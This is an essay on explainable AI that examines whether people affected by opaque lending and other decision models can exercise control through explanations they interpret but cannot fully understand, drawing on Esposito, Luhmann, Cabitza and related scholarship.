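# Controlling Algorithms Through Explanations That Users Cannot Fully Understand

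## Opaque models, explanations and the people who receive them

Lenders, insurers, employers and courts increasingly use statistical models to make decisions about people, and many of these models are so complex that nobody can follow how they get from the input to the result. People instead receive an explanation, which is a message about why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. In the United States, a rejected loan applicant typically receives one in a letter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In the sample for lenders that use credit scoring, the applicant learns that her information "did not score a sufficient number of points for approval of the application". The letter then lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient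 credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit bureau report.

She can read every word of that, but she cannot tell from it how much each item counted or which occupation would have done better, and the lender need not tell her. Under the CFPB's notes to the forms, a lender may write "length of residence" when the problem was "too short a period of residence". The lender must still give her the true reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised a bank against putting "insufficient income" on a mortgage refusal when it had really doubted that the applicant's income would continue.

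The sample letter describes a points system, which a clerk could check by hand. But a lender can send the same four phrases about a model with millions of internal values, even though it may struggle to identify the true reasons itself. The CFPB acknowledged this difficulty in a 2022 circular on "black-box credit models" but still held lenders to their duty, according to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I.* (2023). The agency has since withdrawn the circular, but the underlying regulation still requires specific reasons.

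The applicant has four short phrases, and neither she nor the lender can follow the model behind them. Can the phrases give her any control over what happens to her? In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) argues that users can exercise a form of control by making sense of what a machine communicates about its processes, even if the processes stay obscure. Her claim depends on the difference between comprehension, which means understanding the model's processes well enough to follow how it gets from input to output, and interpretation, which means making sense of what a system communicates about itself, for one's own purposes and without that understanding. Interpretive control is the influence a person gains by interpretation alone.

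### Written rules and learned models

A bank could write a rule to refuse loans to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. The person who chose that limit can defend or change it, and an applicant at 43 per cent knows that she will be refused and why.

A learned model is built differently. As the computer scientist Zachary Lipton describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a learning algorithm takes many paired inputs and outputs and produces a model that predicts the output for a new input. For a lender, each pair might be an old loan file and whether the borrower repaid. A separate decision rule then turns the prediction into an action, such as refusing everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. People choose the data, the type of model and the threshold, but the training procedure determines how much one more credit inquiry counts against a thirty-year-old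 renter with two bank accounts. It does this by adjusting the model's numbers until its errors on the old files are small.

Models learn correlations from their training data. Lipton notes that if the only orange objects in a set of training pictures are basketballs, a model may learn to label everything orange a basketball. He also describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have given asthmatics less of the care that had kept their risk low.

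The designers can usually read every number in the model, run the calculation again and get the same score, but the numbers do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes models whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of calculation, and a feature such as income can play a different role in each layer. This is why, as Esposito notes, general relations of cause and effect become impossible to identify. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives the example of a hiring model that responds to the quality of an applicant's reference letters although nothing in its code mentions them.

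### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow its path from input to output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

A lender that keeps its scoring formula to itself makes the model opaque through secrecy. It may be guarding a trade secret, or it may fear that applicants will game the score. That fear has some basis, since Lipton points out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio simply by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. If the lender publishes its code in full, applicants who cannot read code still lack the skill to understand it. Even the lender's own engineer, with complete access and years of training, cannot follow a large neural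 network through to its result because of the model's nature and scale.

Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an applicant who cannot read code can find someone who can. Neither measure helps much with a network that no expert can follow, and in that case people are likely to get only an explanation.

Opacity also varies from person to person and comes in degrees. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This standard is lenient. Someone who knows that turning a knob raises the volume grasps a causal explanation even if she knows nothing about the circuitry, so Vaassen would count the amplifier as transparent to her to that extent. On a stricter definition, where opacity concerns the path from input to output, the amplifier remains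 opaque to her even though she can work it. The stricter definition is better for testing Esposito's claim because it leaves open whether people can control what they cannot follow, while Vaassen's comes close to settling that question in advance.

### Transparent models and explained models

A transparent model has workings that a person can inspect and follow. Under Lipton's demanding test, a human must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A short scorecard passes. The type of model alone does not determine transparency, because a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable numbers can also mislead. In a simple weighted sum that relates vaccination to the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old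 age, infancy or a weak immune system.

A model may remain just as opaque after it has been explained. Esposito treats transparency as a passive characteristic of a system and explainability as something active, which needs procedures for giving users an account. Many of these accounts are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure generates after the model has produced its output. This lets the builder keep an opaque model without losing accuracy, but the explanation may not accurately describe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model it describes.

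Some explanations are local and concern a single decision, while others are global and concern the model's behaviour overall. Four kinds come up again and again:

- A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output: with two fewer credit inquiries, the applicant would have got the loan.
- A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides the output among the input features, with so much for income and so much against for recent inquiries.
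- An explanation by example presents earlier cases that look similar to the model, such as known tumours that resemble the one in a scan.
- A verbal account is a text in ordinary sentences, which a language model can write.

The lender's letter is closest to a feature attribution without the numbers.

### Affected persons, operators and overseers

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) divide the audience for explanations in several ways. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reports five classes from Langer and colleagues: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from legal requirements, and one of them is data science teams. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports, based on interviews, that engineers and data scientists were the main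 users of explanations of single outputs. They used these explanations to audit models before release, and organisations seldom passed them on to the people affected. Developers, however, can inspect a model and change it. Having to control an algorithm without fully understanding it is a problem for people who cannot do that, and they fall into three groups.

The affected person is the subject of the decision. She asks questions that Mittelstadt and colleagues list, such as whether the system is treating her fairly and what she could do differently next time. She wants to control only her own outcome. A loan applicant, for example, may seek recourse, which means doing what she can to get a better decision in future, such as building up a longer credit record. Or she may turn to contestation, which means demanding that the lender review, correct or revoke its decision.

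An operator uses the system's output to make or approve decisions, as a loan officer does, or a judge who is given a risk score. Some operators approve every output before anyone acts on it, while others watch the system run and stop it if necessary. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) says operators need explanations for two purposes: to decide whether and how to act on an output, and to justify the action. An operator therefore wants to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls "appropriate trust". In corporate lending, justification is the harder part. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), the credit file ought to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, but the bank may have to answer for a file that contains "a rating no one can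 reconstruct".

Overseers are the auditors, regulators and courts that examine a system or the organisation using it. They may demand evidence of compliance with legal and ethical standards, often through rigorous documentation, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes. According to *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), regulators also want to verify fairness and robustness. Overseers use accountability to control how an organisation behaves across thousands of cases. Accountability is the organisation's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

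An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another. The four reasons in the letter give the applicant something to work on, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from one such letter about whether the lender refuses one ethnic group more often than the rest. A table of refusal rates by group would help the regulator but wouldn't show the applicant what to change.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

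Burrell's examples of opaque classification range from spam filters to loan qualification. The two may be equally hard to follow, but a spam filter's mistake usually means a missed email. Vaassen focuses on what he calls life-changing decisions, such as whether a person gets a job, a college place or an enormous insurance premium, because people plan around them. They study for the right degree and drive carefully, and they cannot prepare in this way if they do not know what counts. On that view, a decision is high-stakes when it opens or closes options that a person's plans depend on. It seems reasonable to add that the stakes rise further when the person cannot easily reverse the decision or get the same thing elsewhere.

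Legislators tend to draw the line by subject matter, a cruder test that is easier to apply. Colorado's law of May 2026 covers businesses that use automated systems to "materially influence consequential decisions", and the state's rules under it expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

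### What a person may fail to understand

An applicant who "cannot fully understand" why she was refused a loan may not understand the model, the explanation, or the relation between them. She may be unable to follow how the model got from her details to the refusal. If the explanation is "type of occupation", she knows what the words mean but not whether her job is too insecure, too badly paid or merely rare among the lender's past customers. A loan officer looking at a chart of feature attributions may be no better off if nobody has told him what the numbers measure. Even if the applicant understands the explanation, she may not know how accurately it describes the model, what it leaves out, or whether it would still hold if her circumstances changed.

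Mittelstadt and colleagues examine this last difficulty in a common type of explanation, a simple model that approximates the complex one, often only around a single decision. They compare it to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics breaks down, but an applicant who receives a simplified version of the lender's model does not know where that version does. Mittelstadt and colleagues judge an approximation to be at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading when the recipient does not understand its limits.

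Esposito already grants that users do not understand the model. Someone confused by an explanation at least knows she is confused and can ask again, but someone who misjudges how the explanation relates to the model gets no such warning. Suppose the applicant acts on the last reason in her letter, goes a year without a credit inquiry, and applies again. She understood the letter, and every reason in it was true, but the lender refuses her again because her occupation alone was enough for a refusal under its model.

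## Understanding a model's processes and interpreting what it says about them

The loan applicant who avoided credit inquiries for a year had interpreted her letter sensibly but was refused again. Esposito thinks interpretation can do better. She first made her argument in *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), a paper about AI in law, and generalized it in her 2023 paper. The argument moves from a claim about machines, through a theory of communication, to a conclusion about control. It depends mostly on the theory of communication, and its weakest step is the one from that theory to control.

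### Processes that nobody can follow

Esposito writes that explaining deep learning systems is "hopeless" if an explanation must let people understand what a system does and why. She limits this claim to models that no observer can follow, however experienced, and reserves the word "opacity" for them. Burrell uses the word more broadly. A very large decision tree isn't opaque in Esposito's sense, because somebody could in principle work through it, even though most users may not be able to.

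Her standard example is translation software. The programs translate from Mandarin without any theory of language, and their programmers need not know Mandarin. The software finds regularities in huge quantities of text and uses them to produce more text. An engineer who inspected it would not find a line of reasoning about grammar.

In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, a response to commentators published the same year, Esposito borrows the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state that affects the output, and each input can change that state. Its builder determines every rule it follows, but an outsider cannot predict it because the same input may produce a different output later. Esposito classes self-learning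 algorithms as non-trivial machines and concludes that people should control them as communication partners and do not have to understand them.

That description fits a system that keeps learning while people use it. It fits a lender's model less well if the lender trains it and then runs the same version on every application until the next update. Such a model gives the same score to the same file every time. Nobody can follow the path through its millions of values, but anyone with access can change one item in a file, run it again and see whether the score changes. So even where Esposito is right that the process is inaccessible, people may still be able to study the model's behaviour.

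She does not regard the obscurity itself as new or alarming, since few people understand how their cars or washing machines work. Unlike these machines, algorithms make decisions, such as who gets credit or parole. She thinks people need an explanation of the decision but not of how the algorithm works.

A lender could instead use only models that people can follow. Esposito replies that this would not solve the general problem, citing the philosopher Scott Robbins's point that if we already know which considerations should settle a case, we don't need machine learning. This objection does not seem decisive, because a lender may know that income and payment history are acceptable considerations without knowing how to weigh them. It can learn the weights from old loan files and still have a scorecard short enough to read.

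### Luhmann's concept of communication

Most people think that communication happens when a sender puts a thought into words and a receiver recovers the same thought from them. On this view, an explanation of a model would have to convey some of what happens inside the model, and if the model is opaque, nobody could recover this from the explanation.

Esposito takes her alternative from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that thoughts never pass from one person to another and that what people hear or read only prompts them to form new thoughts of their own. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Esposito uses her own article as the example. It succeeds if readers use it to produce their own ideas, which will depend on their history and interests and will differ from hers.

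Luhmann divided every communication into three selections, which the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio summarises in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). The loan letter can illustrate them:

- *Information.* Out of everything that someone could say about the refusal, the lender picks the applicant's occupation.
- *Utterance.* The lender puts this into three printed words, "type of occupation", when it could have used a chart or a telephone call.
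- *Understanding.* The applicant separates what the lender is telling her from the fact that it is telling her in this way. She may conclude that her work is too irregular, or she may suspect that the lender ticked a box because the law demands reasons.

The communication is complete only when she makes that third selection. "Understanding" is a technical term here that has little to do with comprehending a model, and it doesn't require her to be right. In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), the legal scholar Bernard Keenan and the computer scientist Kacper Sokol apply Luhmann to explainable AI and describe a communication as successful if it serves as the basis for further communication. They add that, on this account, all communication can be regarded as productive misunderstanding, since people carry on by clarifying, disagreeing and correcting themselves.

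If the receiver completes the communication, what happens inside the sender matters much less. Luhmann was thinking of people, who communicate without access to each other's minds. Esposito extends the point to machines. An algorithm has no thoughts to share, but it can still produce something that users turn into information of their own. Esposito calls this artificial communication. When she writes that a machine communicates about its processes, she does not mean that it has a mind or intends to inform anyone.

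### Reformulation and meta-communication

People usually ask for an explanation when someone says something puzzling and the conversation stalls. Esposito adopts Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity". "Connectivity" means that the listener can connect a further remark to what she has heard. A reformulation is a new message with extra material chosen to suit the request, and it need not retrace the steps that led to the original message. People explain their decisions without describing their neurons, and Esposito sees no reason to require more of a machine.

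A loan refusal therefore has no single correct explanation. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, while the loan officer may want to know whether the score took account of the applicant's recent promotion. On Esposito's view, they should get different answers even though they are asking about the same output of the same model.

Both questions belong to what Esposito calls meta-communication, or communication about communication, a term she takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and from Luhmann. If someone is told "Your application is refused", an exchange about where that result came from, what data went into it and how current the data were is meta-communication. Esposito wants machines to be able to take part in such exchanges. Post-hoc explanations such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, already provide some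 of the technical means. She accepts that the information in these explanations will usually differ from what the model used.

Esposito counts an explanation as successful if the partner understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. The standard refusal letter does rather badly by this test, because the applicant can object to "type of occupation" but hardly knows what she is objecting to. If she could ask what was wrong with her occupation and learn that past borrowers in seasonal work had often missed payments, she could send the lender her year-round contract or ask whether a second job would help.

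Few explanation tools allow this kind of exchange. Keenan and Sokol complain that researchers have eagerly adopted the social science finding that people like counterfactual explanations but mostly neglected the finding that people want a dialogue. Even tools that recommend a series of steps towards a better decision take little or no input from the person who has to carry them out. Some systems let users customise the counterfactuals they receive, but only within a fixed protocol.

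Keenan and Sokol also doubt that a machine can communicate. An explainer (the program that produces the explanations) can select information about the model and a form in which to present it. It cannot carry out Luhmann's third selection, so in their view it only simulates communication. If the applicant takes "occupation" to mean "salary", a human clerk may notice the mistake from her next question, but an explainer can respond only in ways its designers prepared. Neither the explainer nor the model can "change its mind" when she makes a good point.

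Esposito's language of partners and dialogue can obscure this difference, although she stresses in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that the artificial partner has no direct access to the world and only simulates empathy. Her test of success includes objecting, and people object in the hope that somebody will reconsider. If the machine can't reconsider, the lender has to provide a person who can.

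Researchers in Germany are working on the dialogue itself. In *Explaining Machines* (2023), Esposito describes a research centre at the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn with more than €14 million for its first four years. Its members treat explanation as something the two sides construct together, and they distinguish their work from attempts to make the inside of a system more transparent.

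### From conversation to control

Esposito concludes that users can exercise a form of control even though the model stays opaque. If explanation is communication, people can receive an explanation without being able to follow the model's process. A reformulation that suits their request then lets them continue the exchange.

Her use of "control" shifts between two meanings. She writes that explanations give people clues that let a communication "move forward in a controlled, non-arbitrary way". This is control over a conversation, in which each remark responds to the last and the parties know what they are talking about. Elsewhere she means that users can check, use or challenge the machine's results, which is control over a decision. Luhmann's theory supports the first kind of control well, but it does not establish the second without further premises. For example, a loan applicant might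 have an orderly and satisfying exchange with a lender that has already decided to ignore everything the applicant says.

Her replies could affect the outcome only if what she learned from the explanation was accurate enough to act on and somebody with power over the decision took notice. Communication in Luhmann's sense requires neither. He can count an exchange as successful even when both parties have got everything wrong, as long as they keep talking.

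Still, much of the argument holds. Esposito has shown that an explanation can be useful to a person who will never understand the model, though she has not shown how often this happens. Anyone who claims that control is impossible without understanding has to respond to her argument.

### Mechanism and gist

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the engineer David Broniatowski draws on psychology to make a similar distinction between explaining a model's output and interpreting it. In his terms, an explanation describes in detail the mechanism that produced the output. An interpretation gives the gist, the simple meaning of the output in light of the person's goals and background knowledge.

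His simplest example is a dashboard warning light. The explanation is that the car's software has detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

He also describes an algorithm that recommends turning down a rental applicant. An explanation would give the equation, a logistic regression with particular coefficients, and show that the applicant's data produce a result below the threshold. An interpretation would be that she looks like a risk because she has no rental history. She can understand from this that she should build up a rental history, even if she knows nothing about machine learning.

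Broniatowski and Esposito use the word "explanation" differently. He means roughly an account of a model's inner workings, which she thinks nobody can give for deep learning. Her explanations are meant to produce what he calls interpretations. Both agree, however, that most people can get by without knowing the mechanism. Broniatowski relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that the mind stores an exact version of what it takes in and, at the same time, one or more simpler gists. People then prefer to decide on the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. For example, someone planning a day at the beach reduces a probability distribution for hourly rainfall to "essentially no chance of rain".

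A gist is simple, but forming a good one can take a lot of knowledge. Broniatowski imagines several programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One is right only 26.7 per cent of the time, and a novice would reject it as the worst of the set. A computer scientist would see that it is informative, because swapping its two labels makes it right 73.3 per cent of the time. The program that is right 52.4 per cent of the time is nearly useless, because it is barely better than tossing a coin.

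This complicates the hope that interpretation will spare users the need for expertise. The loan applicant has the same difficulty as the novice if she doesn't know how lenders think about seasonal work. Broniatowski expects people to differ in this respect, and he recommends that designers tailor a system's output to different types of user.

His examples also depend on someone else understanding the system. The driver can safely ignore the fuel system because the mechanic understands it. The rental applicant gets good advice because an analyst could look at the equation and confirm that rental history made the largest contribution. Broniatowski notes that deep neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way. With the models Esposito has in mind, the user may get an equally clear gist, but no expert can confirm it by examining the model.

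### Interpretation as a modest kind of understanding

If the rental applicant grasps that a longer rental history would have helped her, she seems to understand at least something about the algorithm. Perhaps interpretation differs from comprehension only in degree, as a smaller amount of understanding.

Many philosophers who work on understanding hold that to understand something is to grasp how it depends on other things, which gives this idea some support. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a parent tells a child that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child then knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. An electrician who could say which other faults would have started a fire, and which would only have blown a fuse, understands it well. There can be many degrees of understanding between these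 two cases.

Understanding does not have to be exact either. Henk de Regt argues that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. A loan officer who has used a scoring model for years may be able to tell at a glance which files will get poor scores and what would improve them, even though she could not trace any score through the model.

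A description can help people understand something even if it is not true. Physics students learn about an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, yet the model helps people understand why the pressure in a sealed container rises with the temperature. Catherine Elgin calls such useful departures from the truth "felicitous falsehoods". A simplified account of a lender's model might help an applicant in the same way, provided the applicant knew its limits as physicists know those of the ideal gas law.

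On these views, a person who receives a counterfactual explanation gains some understanding. If she correctly learns that two fewer inquiries would have got her the loan, she has grasped one way in which the decision depended on her file. She understands something about the model's behaviour. Comprehension concerns the path from input to output, and she may know a great deal about the behaviour and nothing about the path. She would therefore differ from an engineer who could follow every step partly in how much she understands and partly in what she understands.

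Successful interpretation can also fall short of modest understanding, because the explanation may be false. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters "type of occupation" as the reason for a decision when the real reason was a missed payment. The applicant asks about it, the clerk gives her a plausible answer about seasonal work, and she argues her case. The explanation succeeds by Esposito's test, since she has responded, objected and elaborated. But she has learned nothing true about how the model treated her file. An interpretation amounts to understanding only if the explanation correctly identifies at least some of what the model's output depends on.

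Esposito comes close to granting this. She borrows a definition of an explainable model as one whose function a person can understand without any account of its internal structure. She says it is enough if the observer understands "what the algorithm does" well enough to elaborate, control and possibly contest its results. This requires more than continued conversation, because an observer can't learn what an algorithm does from an explanation that is wrong about it. If interpretive control requires this modest understanding, then the faithfulness of explanations matters much more than one would guess from the theory of communication.

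### Explanations that persuade

Federico Cabitza of the University of Milano-Bicocca raised a different worry in a reply published with Esposito's 2021 paper. He thinks explanations may weaken people's judgement because they are persuasive.

Cabitza begins with a habit he calls the alethic stance, from the Greek word for truth. People tend to regard a computer's output as more scientific and objective than anything a human could tell them. That is reasonable with a calculator, which follows fixed rules to a right answer. A learned model usually produces a score that expresses how uncertain its prediction is, but the program then applies a threshold, and the user sees only "ill" or "healthy", or "guilty" or "innocent", which looks like a finding. He argues that such a model gives us information only about the cases in its training data, although we want information about the new case in front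 of us.

Cabitza thinks explanations matter so much to people because they want machine learning to relieve them of uncertainty and to convince others that they made an informed decision. A system that is easier to explain is more convincing, so it misleads people more effectively when it is wrong. Cabitza calls this the white box paradox. It builds on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. A loan officer who would have questioned a score of 412 on its own may accept it when it comes with a chart of reasons.

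Cabitza reported no experiment in the reply and said that the paradox needed further research. He mentioned one remedy, building small inefficiencies into a system to keep users alert, but feared that a technical fix would leave the alethic stance unchallenged and probably make matters worse. He wanted a change of culture in which people stop treating these systems as agents they can communicate with and instead see them as distorting lenses through which we look at the present using records of past cases.

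Esposito agreed with Cabitza that the problem is how we want to relate to machines, and replied that her paper tried to work this out. She also accepted his criticism of the alethic stance. She thinks good explanations help people resist it, because they give users clues for making sense of a machine's results themselves. She connected his warning to her concern about law, where she argues that machine explanations are too precise and leave people too little room for interpretation.

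This is gracious, but it doesn't resolve the paradox. Esposito describes how an explanation can help a person who is inclined to question it, while Cabitza's point is that the same explanation may remove that inclination. Someone who meets Esposito's test of success, by understanding enough to object, may still be so impressed that she never does. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the person, the task and the kind of explanation, and we can only find out through experiments. Until then, the paradox is a reason not to take a user's satisfaction with an explanation as a sign that she is in control.

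The disagreement about whether the machine is a lens or a partner matters less than it seems. Esposito and Cabitza both deny that the machine means anything by its output, and both want users to remain active. The practical difference, if there is one, is that designers who follow Esposito will work on improving users' conversations with the machine, while those who follow Cabitza will worry that a fluent machine encourages the wrong attitude.

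### What a successful explanation leaves open

At the end of her 2023 paper, Esposito herself notes that a successful explanation lets users make sense of what the machine communicates to them, but does not ensure that they use the results in the right way or that the consequences are good. She assigns that question to research on responsible AI and calls it completely open.

Esposito had given an example of this gap in 2021, when she distinguished a formally correct result from a valid or desirable one. Suppose a police force uses an algorithm that correctly predicts who is likely to offend. Following the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, she argues that the people it identifies may be the least able to change their behaviour, because they often have no choice. If the police concentrate on them and neglect others who would have responded to surveillance, crime may go up. The policy could fail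 even if officers had an accurate prediction and a clear explanation of it.

This limit is reasonable as a division of labour, but it makes the conclusion about control harder to assess. If a person makes sense of an explanation but harms herself by acting on it, she has not gained much control in any sense she would care about.

Keenan and Sokol place more of the burden on organisations. A doctor interprets a prediction according to medical protocols, so whether she "understands" it depends on what those protocols let her do next as well as on her own thinking. They cite a study of Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Doctors asked for the causes behind its predictions, which the model could not provide. The developers focused on showing that the tool worked within the existing relations between staff.

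Keenan and Sokol compare this with a blood test. Doctors don't normally question the result or ask for reasons, because a manufacturer, a certification body and the technician who inspects the machine have taken responsibility for making it reliable. This gives the hospital considerable control over a device that its doctors may not understand, without anyone having to explain individual results. If this works for blood tests, explanations are one of several ways to control an opaque system.

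They are equally cautious about law. They write that an explanation is not in itself a legal remedy, although a court may rely on one to decide whether somebody is owed a remedy. They also point out that the parties to a dispute have opposing interests. A lender that can choose among several explanations for a refusal has an incentive to choose the one that suits it.

Esposito's more recent writing does not close these gaps. She published a book in German in 2024 on communication with incomprehensible machines, and in July 2025 she applied her theory to ChatGPT and similar systems in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*. There she asks how people can control the results of algorithms that work incomprehensibly and are inevitably biased, and answers that these new ways of communicating require specific controls and criteria, "which are not yet available". She is discussing generative AI in general,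 including problems such as fabricated images as well as opaque decisions, so she is not retracting her earlier position. But her answer is noticeably less confident than the earlier papers, in which a suitable explanation was supposed to supply the control.

Fenoglio makes the most direct recent criticism of the framework, though he accepts most of it. He agrees that the receiver completes a communication and that a machine can take part without a mind. But he objects that Luhmann and Esposito can explain how an output enters a conversation, not why it counts as correct or justified, or who has to answer for it. To address this, he turns to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making an assertion means taking on a commitment. Others can challenge the commitment, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from it. A language model produces sentences that look like assertions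 but takes on no commitments, so on Fenoglio's account people carry all the responsibility and do all the checking.

He makes the same complaint about Keenan and Sokol, which seems a little harsh given what they say about remedies and responsibility. The complaint is stronger against Esposito, because she explicitly sets aside the question of whether people use an explanation well.

Fenoglio writes about language models, but the same point applies to the refusal letter. If "type of occupation" is false, the lender must answer for it, because the lender made a commitment by sending the letter and the model made none. But someone has to find out that the reason is false. If nobody at the lender checks, the applicant has to, without ever having seen the model or anyone else's file.

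## Whether machine explanations can work as human reasons do

Esposito's case rests partly on a comparison with people, who can explain a decision without describing their neurons. Esposito adds that people usually explain a decision after making it, and that explaining it does not affect how they decide. If that is right, an applicant who gets four machine-generated phrases is no worse off than one who gets four phrases from a bank manager.

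Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people's explanations reveal little about how they decided. But giving an explanation may well affect how they decide later. A manager who gives a reason for one decision may feel obliged to apply it to the next applicant, which would give other people some control over her decisions.

### What people know about their own decisions

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and offer plausible causes instead.

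In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), the philosopher Uwe Peters discusses an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

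Professionals have the same problem with less trivial decisions, even when, as in parole cases, they have a file and a list of criteria to consult. According to a review cited in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues, 2019), prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although the great majority do their utmost to be impartial. A human credit checker is unlikely to mention an applicant's appearance in the letter, yet the paper quotes a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with such a checker than an unshaven one.

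### The charge of a double standard

On this evidence, Zerilli and colleagues argue that many advocates of transparency hold machines to a standard that no human decision-maker could meet. They criticize a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee was prepared to delay the use of neural networks for this reason.

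Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of machine decisions should resemble the ones people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires and ignore the underlying machinery. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A complete record of her brain states would be far longer and no use to her friends. The researchers suggest telling people how much each factor counted in a machine's decision, or what would have changed the result. A car insurer might mark "trips taken at night" with two plus signs to show that night driving raised the predicted risk of an accident.

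The double standard seems to come partly from overconfidence. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that we demand less of judges, recruiters and doctors because we wrongly believe we understand how they decide (reported in Young, 2022).

Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the charge to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, people are wrong to worry that it should be more transparent. This makes the charge sound broader than it was, because Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object mainly to demands to see a machine's inner workings. They would probably accept stricter standards for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

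Even if people and machines are equally opaque, both may be too opaque. Vaassen points out that opacity can upset people's plans no matter who or what makes the decision. Hidden criteria harm job applicants in the same way whether a hiring committee or an algorithm applies them, and we can ask for more openness in both cases without a double standard.

### When a machine should explain more than a person

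Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on a Lion Air flight in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned and reported the wrong angle, the system pushed the nose down. An engineer told only that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it would not learn to add a second sensor, so the investigators needed an explanation of the design.

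We can seldom explain a human decision by the design of the brain, because neuroscientists do not know enough about it. We can often explain an algorithm's decision by its design, and we can also change the algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we bear more responsibility for what algorithms do and should hold them to a higher standard by default, though other considerations can override this default.

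They also doubt that every machine can supply human-style reasons. Suppose an image classifier takes 1,200 pixel colours as input and combines some of them, for example by raising one to the seventh power and dividing by the cube of another. The combination may help the classifier recognise dogs, but it may not correspond to anything like the belief that dogs have four legs. In that case, the classifier has no human-style reason that an explainer could report.

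The crash is a good argument for letting investigators examine a system's design, but it applies less well to the models that concern Esposito. An engineer could find the fault and state it in a sentence, whereas the design explanation for a deep network may be the unreadable combination of pixels. Investigators also want a different kind of explanation than Mary's friends do. Zerilli and colleagues can accept that an accident inquiry needs to know how a system is designed and still deny that a loan applicant does.

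### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters accepts that people often misreport the causes of their decisions, but he denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. When people state a reason, they also commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with it, an effect he calls regulative. Suppose a recruiter rejects someone, citing lack of work experience, and then, with no new evidence, treats lack of experience as unimportant in the next application. Her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency rather than just revise their view of what matters to her. Because she expects this, she has a motive to make her future decisions fit the reason she gave.

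A judge is under more pressure than a recruiter to apply her reasons consistently. If she refuses bail because a defendant missed two hearings, and then grants it to someone with the same record, a lawyer can ask her to point to a relevant difference. Her reason may have been a poor description of why she refused bail in the first case, but it limits what she can decide in the second.

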